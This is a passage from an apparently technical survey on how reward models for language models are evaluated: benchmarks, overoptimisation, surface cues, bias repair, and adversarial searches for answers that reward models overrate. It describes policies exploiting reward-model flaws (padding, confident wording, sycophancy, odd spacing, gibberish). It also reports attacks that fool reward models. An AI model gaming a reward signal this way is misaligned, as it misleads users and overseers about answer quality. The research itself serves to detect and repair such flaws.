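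This is a good way to train a reward model on few labels, but when used to check one, it can miss serious errors because the probability p comes from the reward model itself. If the model assigns a 99% probability to people preferring an answer they would in fact reject, the rule gives that pair little weight, although a single human judgment would expose the error. ReQueST's search for the highest predicted reward is better suited to finding such confident mistakes. A designer could reserve some of the labelling budget for the highest-scoring answers, each paired with a trusted answer to the same prompt. The disagreements should be examined individually, because deliberately chosen pairs give a biased estimate of overall accuracy.

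## Whose answers are in a language-model reward benchmark

Most developers of language models test their reward models on a public benchmark rather than constructing new test pairs for each one. The benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with answers that other language models wrote earlier. People or programs have marked these answers as right or wrong, or better or worse, and the usual score is the reward model's accuracy on them.

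Whether an accuracy is good depends on the benchmark's format. With one right and one wrong answer per prompt, guessing gives 50%. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) puts three wrong answers beside most right ones, so guessing gives 25%. A reward model that picks the right answer in 90% of separate pairs would rank it first in about 73% of these groups (0.9³) if its errors were independent. Reward models score about 20 points lower on this benchmark than on its predecessor, RewardBench, and the format alone probably accounts for some of that drop.

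### Why a trained policy soon writes different answers

When developers train a policy on a reward model, they usually subtract a penalty like the one for the computer-use agents, β times the KL divergence from the starting policy. The policy that maximises reward minus this penalty gives each answer y a probability proportional to

π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

where π₀(y) is its probability under the starting policy and r(y) is its reward.

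Suppose a prompt has two possible answers. A is correct, B is confident but wrong, and the starting policy writes A 90% of the time. The reward model makes a small mistake and scores B 0.18 higher than A. With β = 0.05, the value used in Malik and colleagues' main training runs, the odds of B grow by a factor of e^(0.18/0.05), or about 37. The trained policy therefore writes B 80% of the time.

Best-of-N selection has a similar effect without any training. The developer samples N answers from the policy and keeps the one with the highest reward. If B makes up 10% of the policy's answers, a sample of 32 includes at least one B 97% of the time, and the developer keeps a B because it has the highest reward.

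Further optimisation can widen the gap between the learned reward and what people want. Researchers call this overoptimisation and usually cite *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023).

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, showed that reward models which look equally good on familiar answers can perform differently on unfamiliar ones. They compared ordinary reward models with those derived from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preferences without a separate reward model. The trained policy implies a reward, β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)), which a developer can use to score answers.

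On held-out pairs from the same source as the training data, the ordinary and implicit reward models were nearly level, with the ordinary one ahead in 52% of experiments. On data from other sources, the ordinary model was ahead in over 90%. It also did better when Lin and colleagues kept the prompts and replaced only the answers, with new ones from a Llama 3 model and a further-trained version of it. They then used one reward model of each kind to train a small policy for two more rounds. The policy's win rate against GPT-4 reached 13.9% with the ordinary reward model and 11.1% with the implicit one.

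### On-policy and off-policy risk

Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, gives a formal way to describe the difference between a benchmark's answers and a policy's own. Let ρ be the distribution of prompts, π(y | x) the probability that the policy answers prompt x with y, and q(y | x) the probability that the benchmark supplies y. A loss ℓ(x, y) between 0 and L_max measures how bad the answer is. Then

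on-policy risk = average of ℓ(x, y) with x from ρ and y from π

off-policy risk = average of ℓ(x, y) with x from ρ and y from q

Razeghi has in mind an audit of a language model, where the loss might measure toxicity. The definitions also apply to checking a reward model if the loss is 1 for an answer the reward model overrates and 0 otherwise. In the example with two answers, suppose the benchmark contains them in the same proportions as the starting policy produces them.

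| Answer | Loss | Share in the benchmark | Share from the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B | 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Risk | | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The reward model overrates 10% of the benchmark's answers and 80% of the answers that its own policy writes.

Razeghi bounds the gap between the risks by 2 × L_max × TV, where TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. Here TV is (0.7 + 0.7)/2 = 0.7, so the bound is 1.4. This excludes nothing, because both risks lie between 0 and 1 and so can't differ by more than 1. If the loss is never negative, the factor of 2 is unnecessary and the bound drops to 0.7, which equals the actual gap. Razeghi also proves that the gap is zero for every loss only if the policy and the benchmark have the same distribution of answers.

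In practice the bound is of little use, because two language models rarely write the same long answer word for word, so the total variation distance between them is close to 1. A benchmark can still be informative, because a reward model probably makes similar mistakes on similar answers, but the bound doesn't account for similarity. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how far a benchmark score carries over to a new policy.

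### Preference Proxy Evaluations

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) built the Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) benchmark from answers that models produced in ordinary use or in repeated sampling. They object to earlier benchmarks whose makers created wrong answers by altering right ones, because those errors may not resemble the ones a reward model encounters during training.

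One part of PPE contains 16,038 human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people write a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. The votes come from 6,120 people and cover answers from 20 models. Frick and colleagues favoured models that had already gone through RLHF because they expected their answers to be harder to judge.

The two answers in each pair come from different models, so a reward model may do well partly by recognising the style of the stronger one. This is less useful in training, where all the answers come from one policy. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* similarly suggests that, of two scores computed from these votes, accuracy on single pairs may suit training better than the correlation between the reward model's ranking of the 20 models and the human ranking.

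The other part avoids this problem. It has 2,555 prompts, each with 32 answers written by one of four models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-9b-it, Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-4o mini. The prompts come from five existing tests of general knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and following instructions, and a program can check every answer. Frick and colleagues generally dropped prompts if more than 90% of a model's answers were right, because they were too easy, or if fewer than 10% were right, because they invited lucky guesses.

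A set of 32 answers, unlike a single pair, can show how well a reward model picks a correct answer as the number of choices grows. For each K from 1 to 32, a program draws K of the answers at random, keeps the one that the reward model scores highest and records whether it is correct. With a good reward model, the share of correct picks rises as K grows. If the share falls, the larger samples contain wrong answers that the reward model scores above correct ones. The share fell for many reward models on the coding test.

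Frick and colleagues chose 32 partly because selecting the best of 32 answers moves the distribution of answers about as far as RLHF does. By a standard formula, the KL divergence from the original distribution is at most ln K − (K − 1)/K, which is about 2.5 for K = 32. Even at the same distance, the two methods can favour different answers, because reinforcement learning can make an answer common even if it would almost never appear in 32 samples from the starting policy.

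Reward models had difficulty telling one model's right answers from its wrong ones. The best reward model averaged 69% on pairs drawn from these sets. On coding, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward got 49% and InternLM2-7B-Reward got 44%, both below the 50% expected from guessing.

### RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues wanted prompts that developers had not already used to test language models. About 70% of their 1,865 prompts are unreleased questions that people asked a chatbot, collected through the WildChat project. PPE's correctness prompts come from well-known tests, so a reward model might do well on them because they were in its training data.

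Most of the answers come from a pool of 20 models, and each of the six subsets has a different method for obtaining right and wrong answers.

| Subset | Prompts | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models judge them accurate | The same judges find errors, some of which the writer was told to make |
| Precise instructions | 160 | A program confirms that they obey an added rule, such as avoiding the letter u | The same model's answers that break the rule |
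| Mathematics | 183 | They match the majority answer, and a person has checked them | They differ from it, and a person has checked them |
| Safety | 450 | They refuse harmful requests as a rubric requires | They comply, in some cases because a system prompt removed the model's restraint |
| Focus | 495 | They address the prompt | They address a slightly different prompt |
| Ties | 102 | Any of several correct answers, such as the colours of the rainbow | Incorrect answers |

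Malik and colleagues used answers from many language models because a benchmark with answers from only one would give an advantage to reward models from the same family. They gave reward models answers from eight language models to 977 prompts and found that each reward model slightly favoured answers from the language model it was built on.

In tests, reward models scored lowest on the subset when all the wrong answers contained natural factual errors, meaning ones a model made without being told to. They were better at spotting errors made on instruction. The final subset mixes the two kinds because natural errors alone would have left too few prompts. This probably makes it somewhat easier than judging the answers of a policy in training, whose factual errors are all natural.

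### Selecting answers and training a policy

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues ran an early test of whether accuracy matters for the final policy. They used one reward model in place of human judgment, which let them measure exactly how good each policy was. They created ten imperfect reward models by flipping different shares of the preferences, and optimised policies on them. More accurate reward models tended to give better policies, but the correlation was weak, and reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different results.

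Frick and colleagues trained language models on several reward models and had visitors to Chatbot Arena compare the trained models. Among the leading reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse language models. Developers may have tuned their reward models to that benchmark, a possibility that Malik and colleagues also raise.

A reward model's score on RewardBench 2 is a good guide to how well it does at best-of-N selection. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models pick one of 16 answers to each question on seven tests, and found a correlation of 0.87 between their average performance and their RewardBench 2 scores. All the answers came from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a fairly weak model, because stronger models got so many of the 16 right that the choice made little difference. The correlation is probably lower for a developer who selects among a strong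 model's answers.

The results were different with reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same Tulu model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tests.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 selection | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tulu models, trained on similar prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
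| Two built on Tulu, trained on other prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Three built on Tulu, deliberately made poor | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

(The selection and PPO columns average different tests, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.)

The three Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at selecting answers. In training, they improved the policy by at most 2.3 points, while the nine in the first row improved it by 5.4 to 6.6. The families are closely related, since Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct start from the same base model and differ in their later training. Changing the strength of the KL penalty did not remove the difference in improvement.

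The correlation between the benchmark score and the result of PPO is 0.72 across all 17 reward models, but only 0.21 without the worst one. The benchmark can identify a badly broken reward model, but among the nine in the first row, a difference of 19 points had no visible effect on the policy.

PPE has the same weakness. Malik and colleagues also ran the 17 reward models on its correctness pairs, and the three Llama-based ones again took the top three places. The errors in those pairs are natural, but models other than the Tulu policy made them, so natural errors alone were not enough to predict what would happen to that policy.

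Malik and colleagues showed that lineage matters but did not test why. One explanation consistent with their results is that selection draws on the fixed policy's ordinary answers, while PPO moves the policy towards answers that the reward model may score inaccurately. Testing this would require human judgments of the trained policies' own answers. Malik and colleagues recommend copying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model and applying it to a model from the policy's own family.

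### Same order, different training signal

Accuracy also ignores the size of the gaps between scores. Malik and colleagues cite *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin and colleagues, 2025), which found that training depends on both a reward model's accuracy and how much its scores vary across the policy's answers to a prompt.

A policy with two possible answers shows why. If it writes the better answer with probability p, and the reward model scores that answer Δ higher than the other, the variance of the reward is p(1 − p)Δ². The slope of the expected reward with respect to the log-odds of the better answer, which pushes the policy towards that answer, is p(1 − p)Δ.

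| Probability of the better answer | Gap in reward | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.0099 |

The ranking is correct in every row, so the accuracy is 100%. In the second row, the reward model scores the answers almost equally, and the policy gets a training signal one hundredth as strong. Best-of-N selection depends only on the order of the scores, so it works equally well whether the gap between them is large or small.

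The third row has the same reward model as the first, but its policy rarely writes the better answer. The variance therefore depends on both the reward model and the policy, and a developer cannot measure it on answers from other models. The Ties subset of RewardBench 2 does test the gaps between scores. A reward model gets credit if the gap between its scores for right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among its scores for right answers. But the subset uses the benchmark's answers, and the gaps may differ for the policy's own answers.

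### Cues that separate right from wrong answers

A benchmark can also hide a flaw because its right answers share a feature besides being right. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, looked for such features in RewardBench 2. A language model read examples without their labels and proposed surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false. Ravuru and Srivastava ran the programs on the answers and kept the patterns associated with right or wrong answers both in one part of the data and in a held-out part.

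An odds ratio measures the strength of each association. In the Safety subset, answers with apologetic words were right 89% of the time, so their odds of being right were 0.89/0.11, or about 8. The odds ratio is 25.5, so the odds for answers without such words were about 0.32, which means they were right about 24% of the time.

| Subset | Cue | Points to | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Refusal phrase after a request for personal information | Right answer | 161 |
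| Safety | Apologetic words | Right answer | 25.5 |
| Mathematics | "let me help you solve this step by step" | Right answer | 22.7 |
| Focus | More than 300 words | Wrong answer | 6.4 |
| Focus | More than three bullet points | Wrong answer | 6.1 |
| Factuality | Section headers | Right answer | 2.8 |

The safety cue is partly legitimate, because refusing is often the right response to a harmful request. But a reward function that gives 1 point for an apology and nothing else would also rank the subset's answers correctly wherever only the right one apologises. A policy trained on it would apologise in response to every request, including a request for a cake recipe. Adding harmless prompts, each with a helpful answer and a needless refusal, would expose the flaw, much as adding the parked car exposed the flawed driving rewards.

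The subset for precise instructions was the only one in which no cue survived, out of 95 candidates. It is also the subset where all four answers to a prompt come from one model, which removes differences in style between writers. That may explain the result, but the subset is one of the smaller ones, and a program that checks for simple patterns can miss subtler cues.

Even when all the answers come from a single model, their length can help predict which is better. PPE's results include a baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which was right on only 31% of the coding pairs. If it always picks the longer answer, as its name suggests, picking the shorter one would be right about 69% of the time and beat all but one of the 15 reward models and language-model judges that Frick and colleagues list.

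Ravuru and Srivastava did not test whether reward models rely on these cues in RewardBench 2. They did test whether text classifiers rely on such cues, by editing a cue out of the text and checking whether the prediction changed. In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, a cue with an odds ratio of 10 had no reliable effect on either of two classifiers. In two collections of film reviews, none of the 13 cues they could test had an effect. A cue in the data is therefore a reason to check a reward model with edited answers, but is not by itself evidence of a fault.

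### Making the comparisons closer

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, studied which benchmark designs best predict overoptimisation. They recommend making right and wrong answers as similar as possible apart from correctness, which would remove many of the cues above. They also recommend testing each reward model on several comparisons that cover a wide range of right and wrong answers, and using answers from many models.

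Wen and colleagues, however, found that taking the test answers from different models did not consistently improve the correlation with the final policy's performance, and that the quality ranks of the chosen and rejected answers mattered more. Both results can be true. The makers of a public benchmark do not know which policy a developer will train, so using varied models makes it more likely that some answers resemble that policy's. A developer who already has a policy can sample from it directly.

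Kim and colleagues warn that benchmark designs whose scores tracked overoptimisation extremely closely were worse at predicting performance on some later tasks. They therefore treat overoptimisation as one useful measurement among others when designing a benchmark.

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, tried to make the two answers to each question differ only in whether they suit the user who asked it. Each of the 2,830 questions comes with criteria that matter to that user. Gemini 3 Flash wrote both answers, following the criteria in the preferred one and avoiding them in the rejected one. Human raters gave the preferred answers 4.8 to 4.9 out of 5 for meeting the criteria and the rejected ones about 1.5.

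The preferred and rejected answers are close in general quality, but not equal. On questions about society and culture, raters scored the preferred answers 4.97 for helpfulness and the rejected ones 4.30, so a reward model could get some pairs right from general quality alone. Even so, the best accuracy in any of the three subject areas was 75.94%. This test gave the reward models no information about the user, so it is unreasonable to expect a perfect score.

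Ma and colleagues also compared the benchmark's ranking of reward models with the quality of the resulting answers. The rank correlation was 0.26 for best-of-16 selection and 0.37 for PPO, compared with at most 0.14 for two earlier sets of personalised preferences. With only six reward models, however, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The policy was a model with half a billion parameters, whose answers probably bear little resemblance to Gemini's. The experiment is at best weak evidence that the benchmark predicts how a reward model will affect a policy's answers.

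### Sampling from the policy in use

For tasks with an automatic check, a developer could follow PPE's procedure with the policy the reward model is meant to train. This would mean sampling 32 answers per prompt at several points in training and checking whether the share of correct picks still rises with K. For other tasks, people would have to judge the new answers, for example in pairs like those in Preference-Based Reward Repair. Reweighting the answers in an old benchmark takes less work, but it cannot add answers the benchmark lacks.

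Some newer test sets contain whole trajectories, which matter for agents that take many steps. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) tests automatic judges on runs by web agents, and the 321 desktop runs in *Interactive Reward Agent* serve a similar purpose for computer use. A judge given a complete run can detect when a sensible-looking step led to a bad result. But the runs come from particular agents, and a new agent may fail in ways that those agents did not.

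Razeghi points out that conversations raise the same difficulty, because each answer shapes what the user writes next. Suppose a trained policy has a 90% chance at each turn of giving the kind of answer that appears in a recorded conversation. Over ten turns, only 35% of its conversations (0.9¹⁰) would stay on the recorded path, and the rest would lead to exchanges that the recording does not contain.

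## Edited and adversarial answers that a reward model overrates

Length, confident wording and agreement with the user can raise a reward model's score for an answer without making the answer better. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that all three biases persist in five current reward models. A standard benchmark can hide such a bias if its right answers tend to be longer or more confident.

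A developer can instead build a test set that targets the bias, either by selecting real comparisons in which people rejected the longer answer or by editing answers to add the suspect feature. If the developer doesn't know what the flaw is, a program can search for answers that the reward model scores too high.

### Real comparisons that the longer answer lost

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, built a test set called Arena-StyleConflict from a public collection of votes on pairs of chatbot answers. They took English, single-turn conversations without code in which the voter had a clear preference. From these they kept the pairs in which the rejected answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the chosen one and had at least as much formatting. They then sampled 1,000 pairs and left the answers unedited.

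They used the set to compare BiasReducer, their method for editing an already trained reward model, with further training on extra preference pairs built by an earlier method, RRM.

| Reward model | Original | Further training | BiasReducer, one edit | BiasReducer, up to four edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 22.9% | 30.2% | 39.3% | 39.7% |
| GRM-3B | 36.2% | 40.3% | 42.2% | 43.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 20.3% | 27.5% | 51.7% | 56.1% |
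| InternLM2-7B | 50.7% | 48.9% | 67.0% | 69.6% |
| GRM-8B | 34.1% | 41.2% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Average | 32.8% | 37.6% | 48.5% | 50.8% |

Guessing would give 50%, and always choosing the longer answer would give 0%. Four of the five original reward models did worse than guessing, so they tended to choose the longer answer. But 32.8% is not their accuracy on ordinary comparisons, because the selection rule removed every pair that the longer answer won.

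For the same reason, the set cannot reveal a correction that goes too far. A reward function that always rates the shorter answer higher would score 100%. Some of the votes are also likely to be unrepresentative. Suppose most people prefer the longer answer in 60% of pairs, and a quarter of voters go against the majority. The longer answer then loses in 45% of pairs, in 30% because most people prefer the shorter answer and in 15% because the voter was in the minority. A third of the selected pairs would therefore have a minority vote, and a reward model that matched majority opinion perfectly would score only 67%.

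BiasReducer's own settings illustrate the risk of overcorrection. The reward models in this test compute the score as a weighted sum of internal features, r = w·h + b. The method estimates a direction C along which the features vary with an attribute such as length, and changes the weights to

w′ = w − λ × (w·C)/(C·C) × C

At λ = 1 the weights no longer respond to that direction, and above 1 they respond in the opposite way. For each attribute, Liu and colleagues chose the λ that changed the scores most without lowering accuracy on 13,172 ordinary pairs by more than 2 percentage points. With one edit, GRM-8B would have gained 22 points on Arena-StyleConflict at λ = 1 but gained only 8.4 at the chosen setting, presumably because the stronger edit lowered accuracy on ordinary pairs too much. Mistral-7B gained 31.4 points at its chosen setting and 21.5 at λ = 1, so its edit probably went past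 neutral and made the model penalise the attribute.

The method also uses the test set's answers and their original scores, but not the votes, to select which attributes to edit. The improved scores therefore come from reward models that Liu and colleagues had adjusted to this particular test set.

A better test of the repair is to train a policy with the edited reward model. Two small language models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, were trained with the original and edited versions of the Mistral-7B reward model, and Claude Sonnet 5 rated the results. Qwen3-4B's average answer grew from 274 to 331 words with the original reward model but only to 285 with the edited one, which also led to higher rated quality (4.53 out of 10 against 4.29). For Llama-3.2-3B, quality was about the same with either reward model, but the edited one led to shorter answers and less flattery.

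### Changing one feature of an answer

Two real answers differ in many ways, so a shorter answer may have scored higher because it was correct, not because it was short. Changing only one feature of an answer makes it easier to tell whether that feature affects the reward model's score. Researchers call the edited answer a counterfactual because it shows what the score would have been without that feature.

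*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to explain a reward model's choices. The explainer reads a prompt and two answers and describes features that might explain why one scored higher. Another language model then adds each feature to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. A feature passes if adding it raises the score and removing it lowers the score. The explainer learned first from examples that GPT-4o wrote, and then from which proposals had passed.

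The edits are necessary because plausible explanations are often wrong. For one reward model, 36% of GPT-4o's proposals and 44–48% of the trained explainers' proposals passed both tests.

Passing both edits shows that a feature affects the score, but the effect may be desirable. When a prompt asked why cattle can fly, adding a plain statement that they cannot fly raised a muddled answer's score from 0.30 to 3.03, as it should. To look for faults, He and colleagues therefore took 50 pairs and kept a reason only if it passed both edits and came from a pair on which the reward model disagreed with people. A language model then merged and filtered the remaining reasons.

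This produced six suspected biases in RM-Mistral-7B. The examples below all edit the same answer, which tells a user to expect about 70% accuracy from an updated model.

| Suspected bias | Example edit |
|---|---|
| Padding | Repeats the 70% figure in a second sentence |
| Polished style | Changes "can expect" to "may anticipate" |
| Restating the prompt | Opens with the earlier accuracy that the user mentioned |
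| Broader scope | Adds a remark about other measures of performance |
| Assertive wording | Changes "can" to "should" |
| Precise uncertainty | Adds that the estimate is 80–90% certain |

Fifty pairs are enough to find common biases, but a bias that appears in 1% of pairs has a 61% chance of not appearing in any of the 50. The second condition leaves even fewer useful pairs, because it discards those on which the reward model and people agree.

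He and colleagues then used the biases to build training data. For each bias, they took 500 human preference pairs and had GPT-4o add the corresponding feature to the rejected answer. A second GPT-4o call checked that the preferred answer was still better and that only the edited answer had the feature. For RM-Mistral-7B, 775 of the 3,000 pairs passed this check and a length limit. They further trained the reward model on these pairs mixed with an equal number of ordinary ones, and trained a control version on the same total amount of ordinary data.

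| Reward model | RewardHackBench: before, control, edited pairs | JudgeBiasBench: before, control, edited pairs |
|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 70.2, 74.8, 77.8 | 62.6, 65.1, 70.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2, 76.2, 78.7 | 69.0, 70.1, 74.5 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 76.9, 77.6, 78.0 | 75.8, 76.4, 76.6 |

Both benchmarks test whether reward models overrate superficially attractive answers. The edited pairs helped, but on RewardHackBench ordinary data alone produced 60–71% of each gain. For the Skywork model, which started out strongest, the edited pairs improved on the control by less than half a point on either benchmark. Accuracy on JudgeBench, a general test, changed by less than 2 points for each reward model.

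An edit rarely changes only one thing. For example, a language model asked to add confidence may also shorten the text or drop a caveat. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, reduce this problem by having models from three companies make the edits. If the reward moves the same way for several of them, the requested feature is more likely to be responsible. They count a feature as a bias if adding it raises the average reward but a language-model judge prefers the version with the feature less than half the time.

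Their method also searches for features that nobody has thought of. A language model proposes features, a program measures how the reward model and the judge respond to each, and the language model then writes variations on the most promising ones. They applied it to Skywork-V2-8B, which at the time ranked first on RewardBench 2. Of 17 candidates in the final test, 10 had statistically significant effects for both the reward model and the judge.

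The oddest preference was for triple spaces between words in answers about politics. The search started with spelling mistakes, which lowered the reward model's scores, then tried doubled words and finally extra spacing, which raised them. A benchmark of ordinary answers would probably miss this, since language models seldom write that way. The effect of an edit also varied by topic. Lists raised the scores of answers to how-to questions but not across a broad mixture of prompts, so a developer has to test an edit on the kinds of prompt where it might matter.

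### Repairing one bias can strengthen another

Training still pushes a policy towards high scores after a known bias is removed. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with the same Skywork reward model, but subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token (a word or part of a word) in an answer. They compared the strongest penalty with no penalty, with four training runs for each.

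| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty would have looked successful if only length had been checked. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so that common test wouldn't have revealed the damage either. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their levels before training, which points to the penalty as the cause. One likely reason is that caveats add length, so a policy penalised for length drops them, and reward models tend to score more confident answers higher.

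Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed test set can always distinguish a real repair from one that shifts the bias or overcorrects it, even if the tester knows the true reward of every answer in the set. This is because the trained policy depends on the starting policy as well as on the reward model. They construct four starting policies for which the test data are identical. Training improves the true reward for two of them, though for one of these it also shifts another bias. For the third, the bias shifts and the true reward doesn't improve, and for the fourth, the correction lowers the true reward without shifting the bias.

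They also prove that one can distinguish the outcomes by measuring the true reward and the other suspect features in answers from the policies trained before and after the repair. In practice, they recommend selecting answers or doing a short training run with at least two starting policies, and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. None of the 30 published repair studies they surveyed reports all the evidence needed. For example, the main training results for BiasReducer cover length and sycophancy but not confidence.

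### Searching for answers that fool the reward model

The third kind of test set comes from optimising answers against the reward model. This resembles the search for high-reward trajectories in control tasks, except that the program looks for bad answers that score high. It therefore needs a source of judgment other than the reward model to tell which answers are bad.

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) train a language model to write answers that the target reward model scores above the average ordinary answer but a second reward model scores very low. They keep the answers with an unusually large gap between the two scores, and judges compare these with ordinary answers. The attack succeeds if the target model scores the adversarial answer higher but the judge prefers the ordinary one.

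For comparison, they trained a policy on the target reward model alone, for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. The table gives success rates in percent for three reward models that ranked highly on RewardBench.

| Target and method | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B, adversarial search | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Skywork 27B, long ordinary training | 20 | 32 | 14 |
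| Llama-Nemotron 70B, adversarial search | 83 | 71 | 24 |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B, long ordinary training | 24 | 7 | 3 |
| Nemotron 340B, adversarial search | 79 | 76 | 82 |
| Nemotron 340B, long ordinary training | 18 | 23 | 19 |

Each reward model had different faults. One gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, one to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and one to text without punctuation. Adversarial answers found for one reward model transferred weakly or not at all to the others, so a developer cannot rely on a set made for someone else's model.

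Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 pairs to the training data, each with an ordinary answer marked as better than an adversarial one, and retrained the reward model from scratch. After two such rounds, the same search no longer succeeded. Policies trained on the new reward model kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as with ordinary RLHF. In a simulated setting, their best performance was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was stability. Adding more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs made results worse, possibly because the pairs were too alike. The process took 672 hours of processor time, compared with 224 for ordinary training.

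Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, search for good answers that a reward model scores too low and bad answers that it scores too high. They take a model trained to write either good answers or bad ones, and use the reward model to steer its choice of words towards the wrong score. Their method was better than simpler ways of altering answers at finding underrated good answers, and about as good at finding overrated bad ones.

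The researchers generated variants for 5% of the training pairs and retrained the reward model with those it had misjudged. On average, it became more resistant to padding, repetition, capital letters and misspellings while maintaining its accuracy on ordinary pairs. Policies trained on it were about as good as those trained on the original reward model. Testing on kinds of alteration that the search was not set up to produce is useful because a reward model could learn to recognise the quirks of one search.

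### Whether such answers would ever occur

A developer could reasonably object that a reward model's high scores for gibberish don't matter if no policy would write any. The comparison with long ordinary training gives this objection some support. Human judges found that the reward model overrated the policy's answers only 18–24% of the time, even after too much training. Bukharin and colleagues found that many of these answers were good, with small oddities such as too much formatting.

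Even if an answer is very rare before training, training can make it common because it selects for high scores. Suppose the starting policy writes a bad answer once in a billion times, and the reward model scores it 1 point above every other answer. With a KL penalty of β = 0.05, the previous section's formula for the optimised policy multiplies the answer's odds by e^20, or about 485 million, so it would make up about a third of the output. With β = 0.2, the factor is only 148, and the answer would remain extremely rare.

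A real training run may never reach such answers, since it can only reinforce answers that the policy produces. A run that samples a million answers from the starting policy has about a 0.1% chance of producing a one-in-a-billion answer. The policy is more likely to reach it if intermediate steps also raise the score. Extra spacing could provide such steps, because Skywork-V2-8B rewarded less extreme versions as well as triple spaces. Gibberish that scores well only in one exact form is probably much harder to reach.

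The retraining results are the best evidence for the reply. Learning to reject the adversarial answers made later training more stable, which should not have happened if those answers had nothing to do with what goes wrong in training. But any strange answers might have had this effect, by teaching the reward model to give unfamiliar text low scores. Bukharin and colleagues partly tested this by comparing their method with RRM, which uses answers borrowed from other prompts. RRM also helped, but less, so the targeted search seems to have contributed to the improvement.

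The 83% success rate depends on the search as much as on the reward model, so it doesn't estimate the share of answers the reward model gets wrong. If the reward model overrates one ordinary answer in 1,000, a perfect search through 5,000 answers would find about five overrated ones, and a test set made of those five would have an error rate of 100%. A weaker search would find fewer failures in the same reward model. Likewise, the failure of the search after two rounds of retraining means only that this search found nothing more. Estimating the error rate in use requires a sample of the answers that the policy actually writes.

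### Who confirms that an answer is bad

The results for Llama-Nemotron 70B depend heavily on the judge. People confirmed 83% of the adversarial answers as worse than ordinary ones, while Llama 405B confirmed only 24%. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the answers may fool language-model judges too. The procedures also differed, because a language-model judge had to give the same verdict when the two answers were swapped. A developer who used only Llama 405B would have concluded that this reward model was fairly robust.

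Language-model judges can also err in the other direction. When a simpler attack on the Skywork reward model replaced words with synonyms, DeepSeek-R1 confirmed 56% of the answers as worse, compared with 20% for people. People judged only 50 examples per method, but the gap is too large for chance alone to explain.

Judgment is also involved before anyone checks the results. If both reward models in the adversarial search overrate an answer, the search has no basis for keeping it, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge. In *RewardExplainer*, GPT-4o both wrote the edited answers and judged whether they were worse, so its errors of judgment could enter the training data. Wang and colleagues checked their candidates by hand before the final test, but their list of 17 still included suggesting a mental health professional to someone distressed by a conspiracy theory, which many people would consider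 good advice.

People don't always judge answers better than a reward model does, particularly on facts. Wang and colleagues asked about events that had never happened and had a language model add invented details to the answers. The details raised the reward by 2.5 points on average, but the language-model judge preferred the version with them only 16% of the time. A person who didn't know the event was fictitious might well prefer the version with the invented details too, so for this kind of flaw the judge needs the facts as well as the two answers.

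## Choosing a few test labels without biasing the score

People can judge only a small part of a large pool of comparisons, so a developer has to choose which pairs to send them. Sending the pairs that look most suspicious, such as those that several reward models score differently, is a good way to find disagreements between people and the reward function. But, as with adversarial answers, it is a bad way to estimate how common those disagreements are. A developer who knows how likely each pair was to be selected can correct for this and use the same labels (people's judgments of the pairs) for both purposes.

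### Weighting by group size

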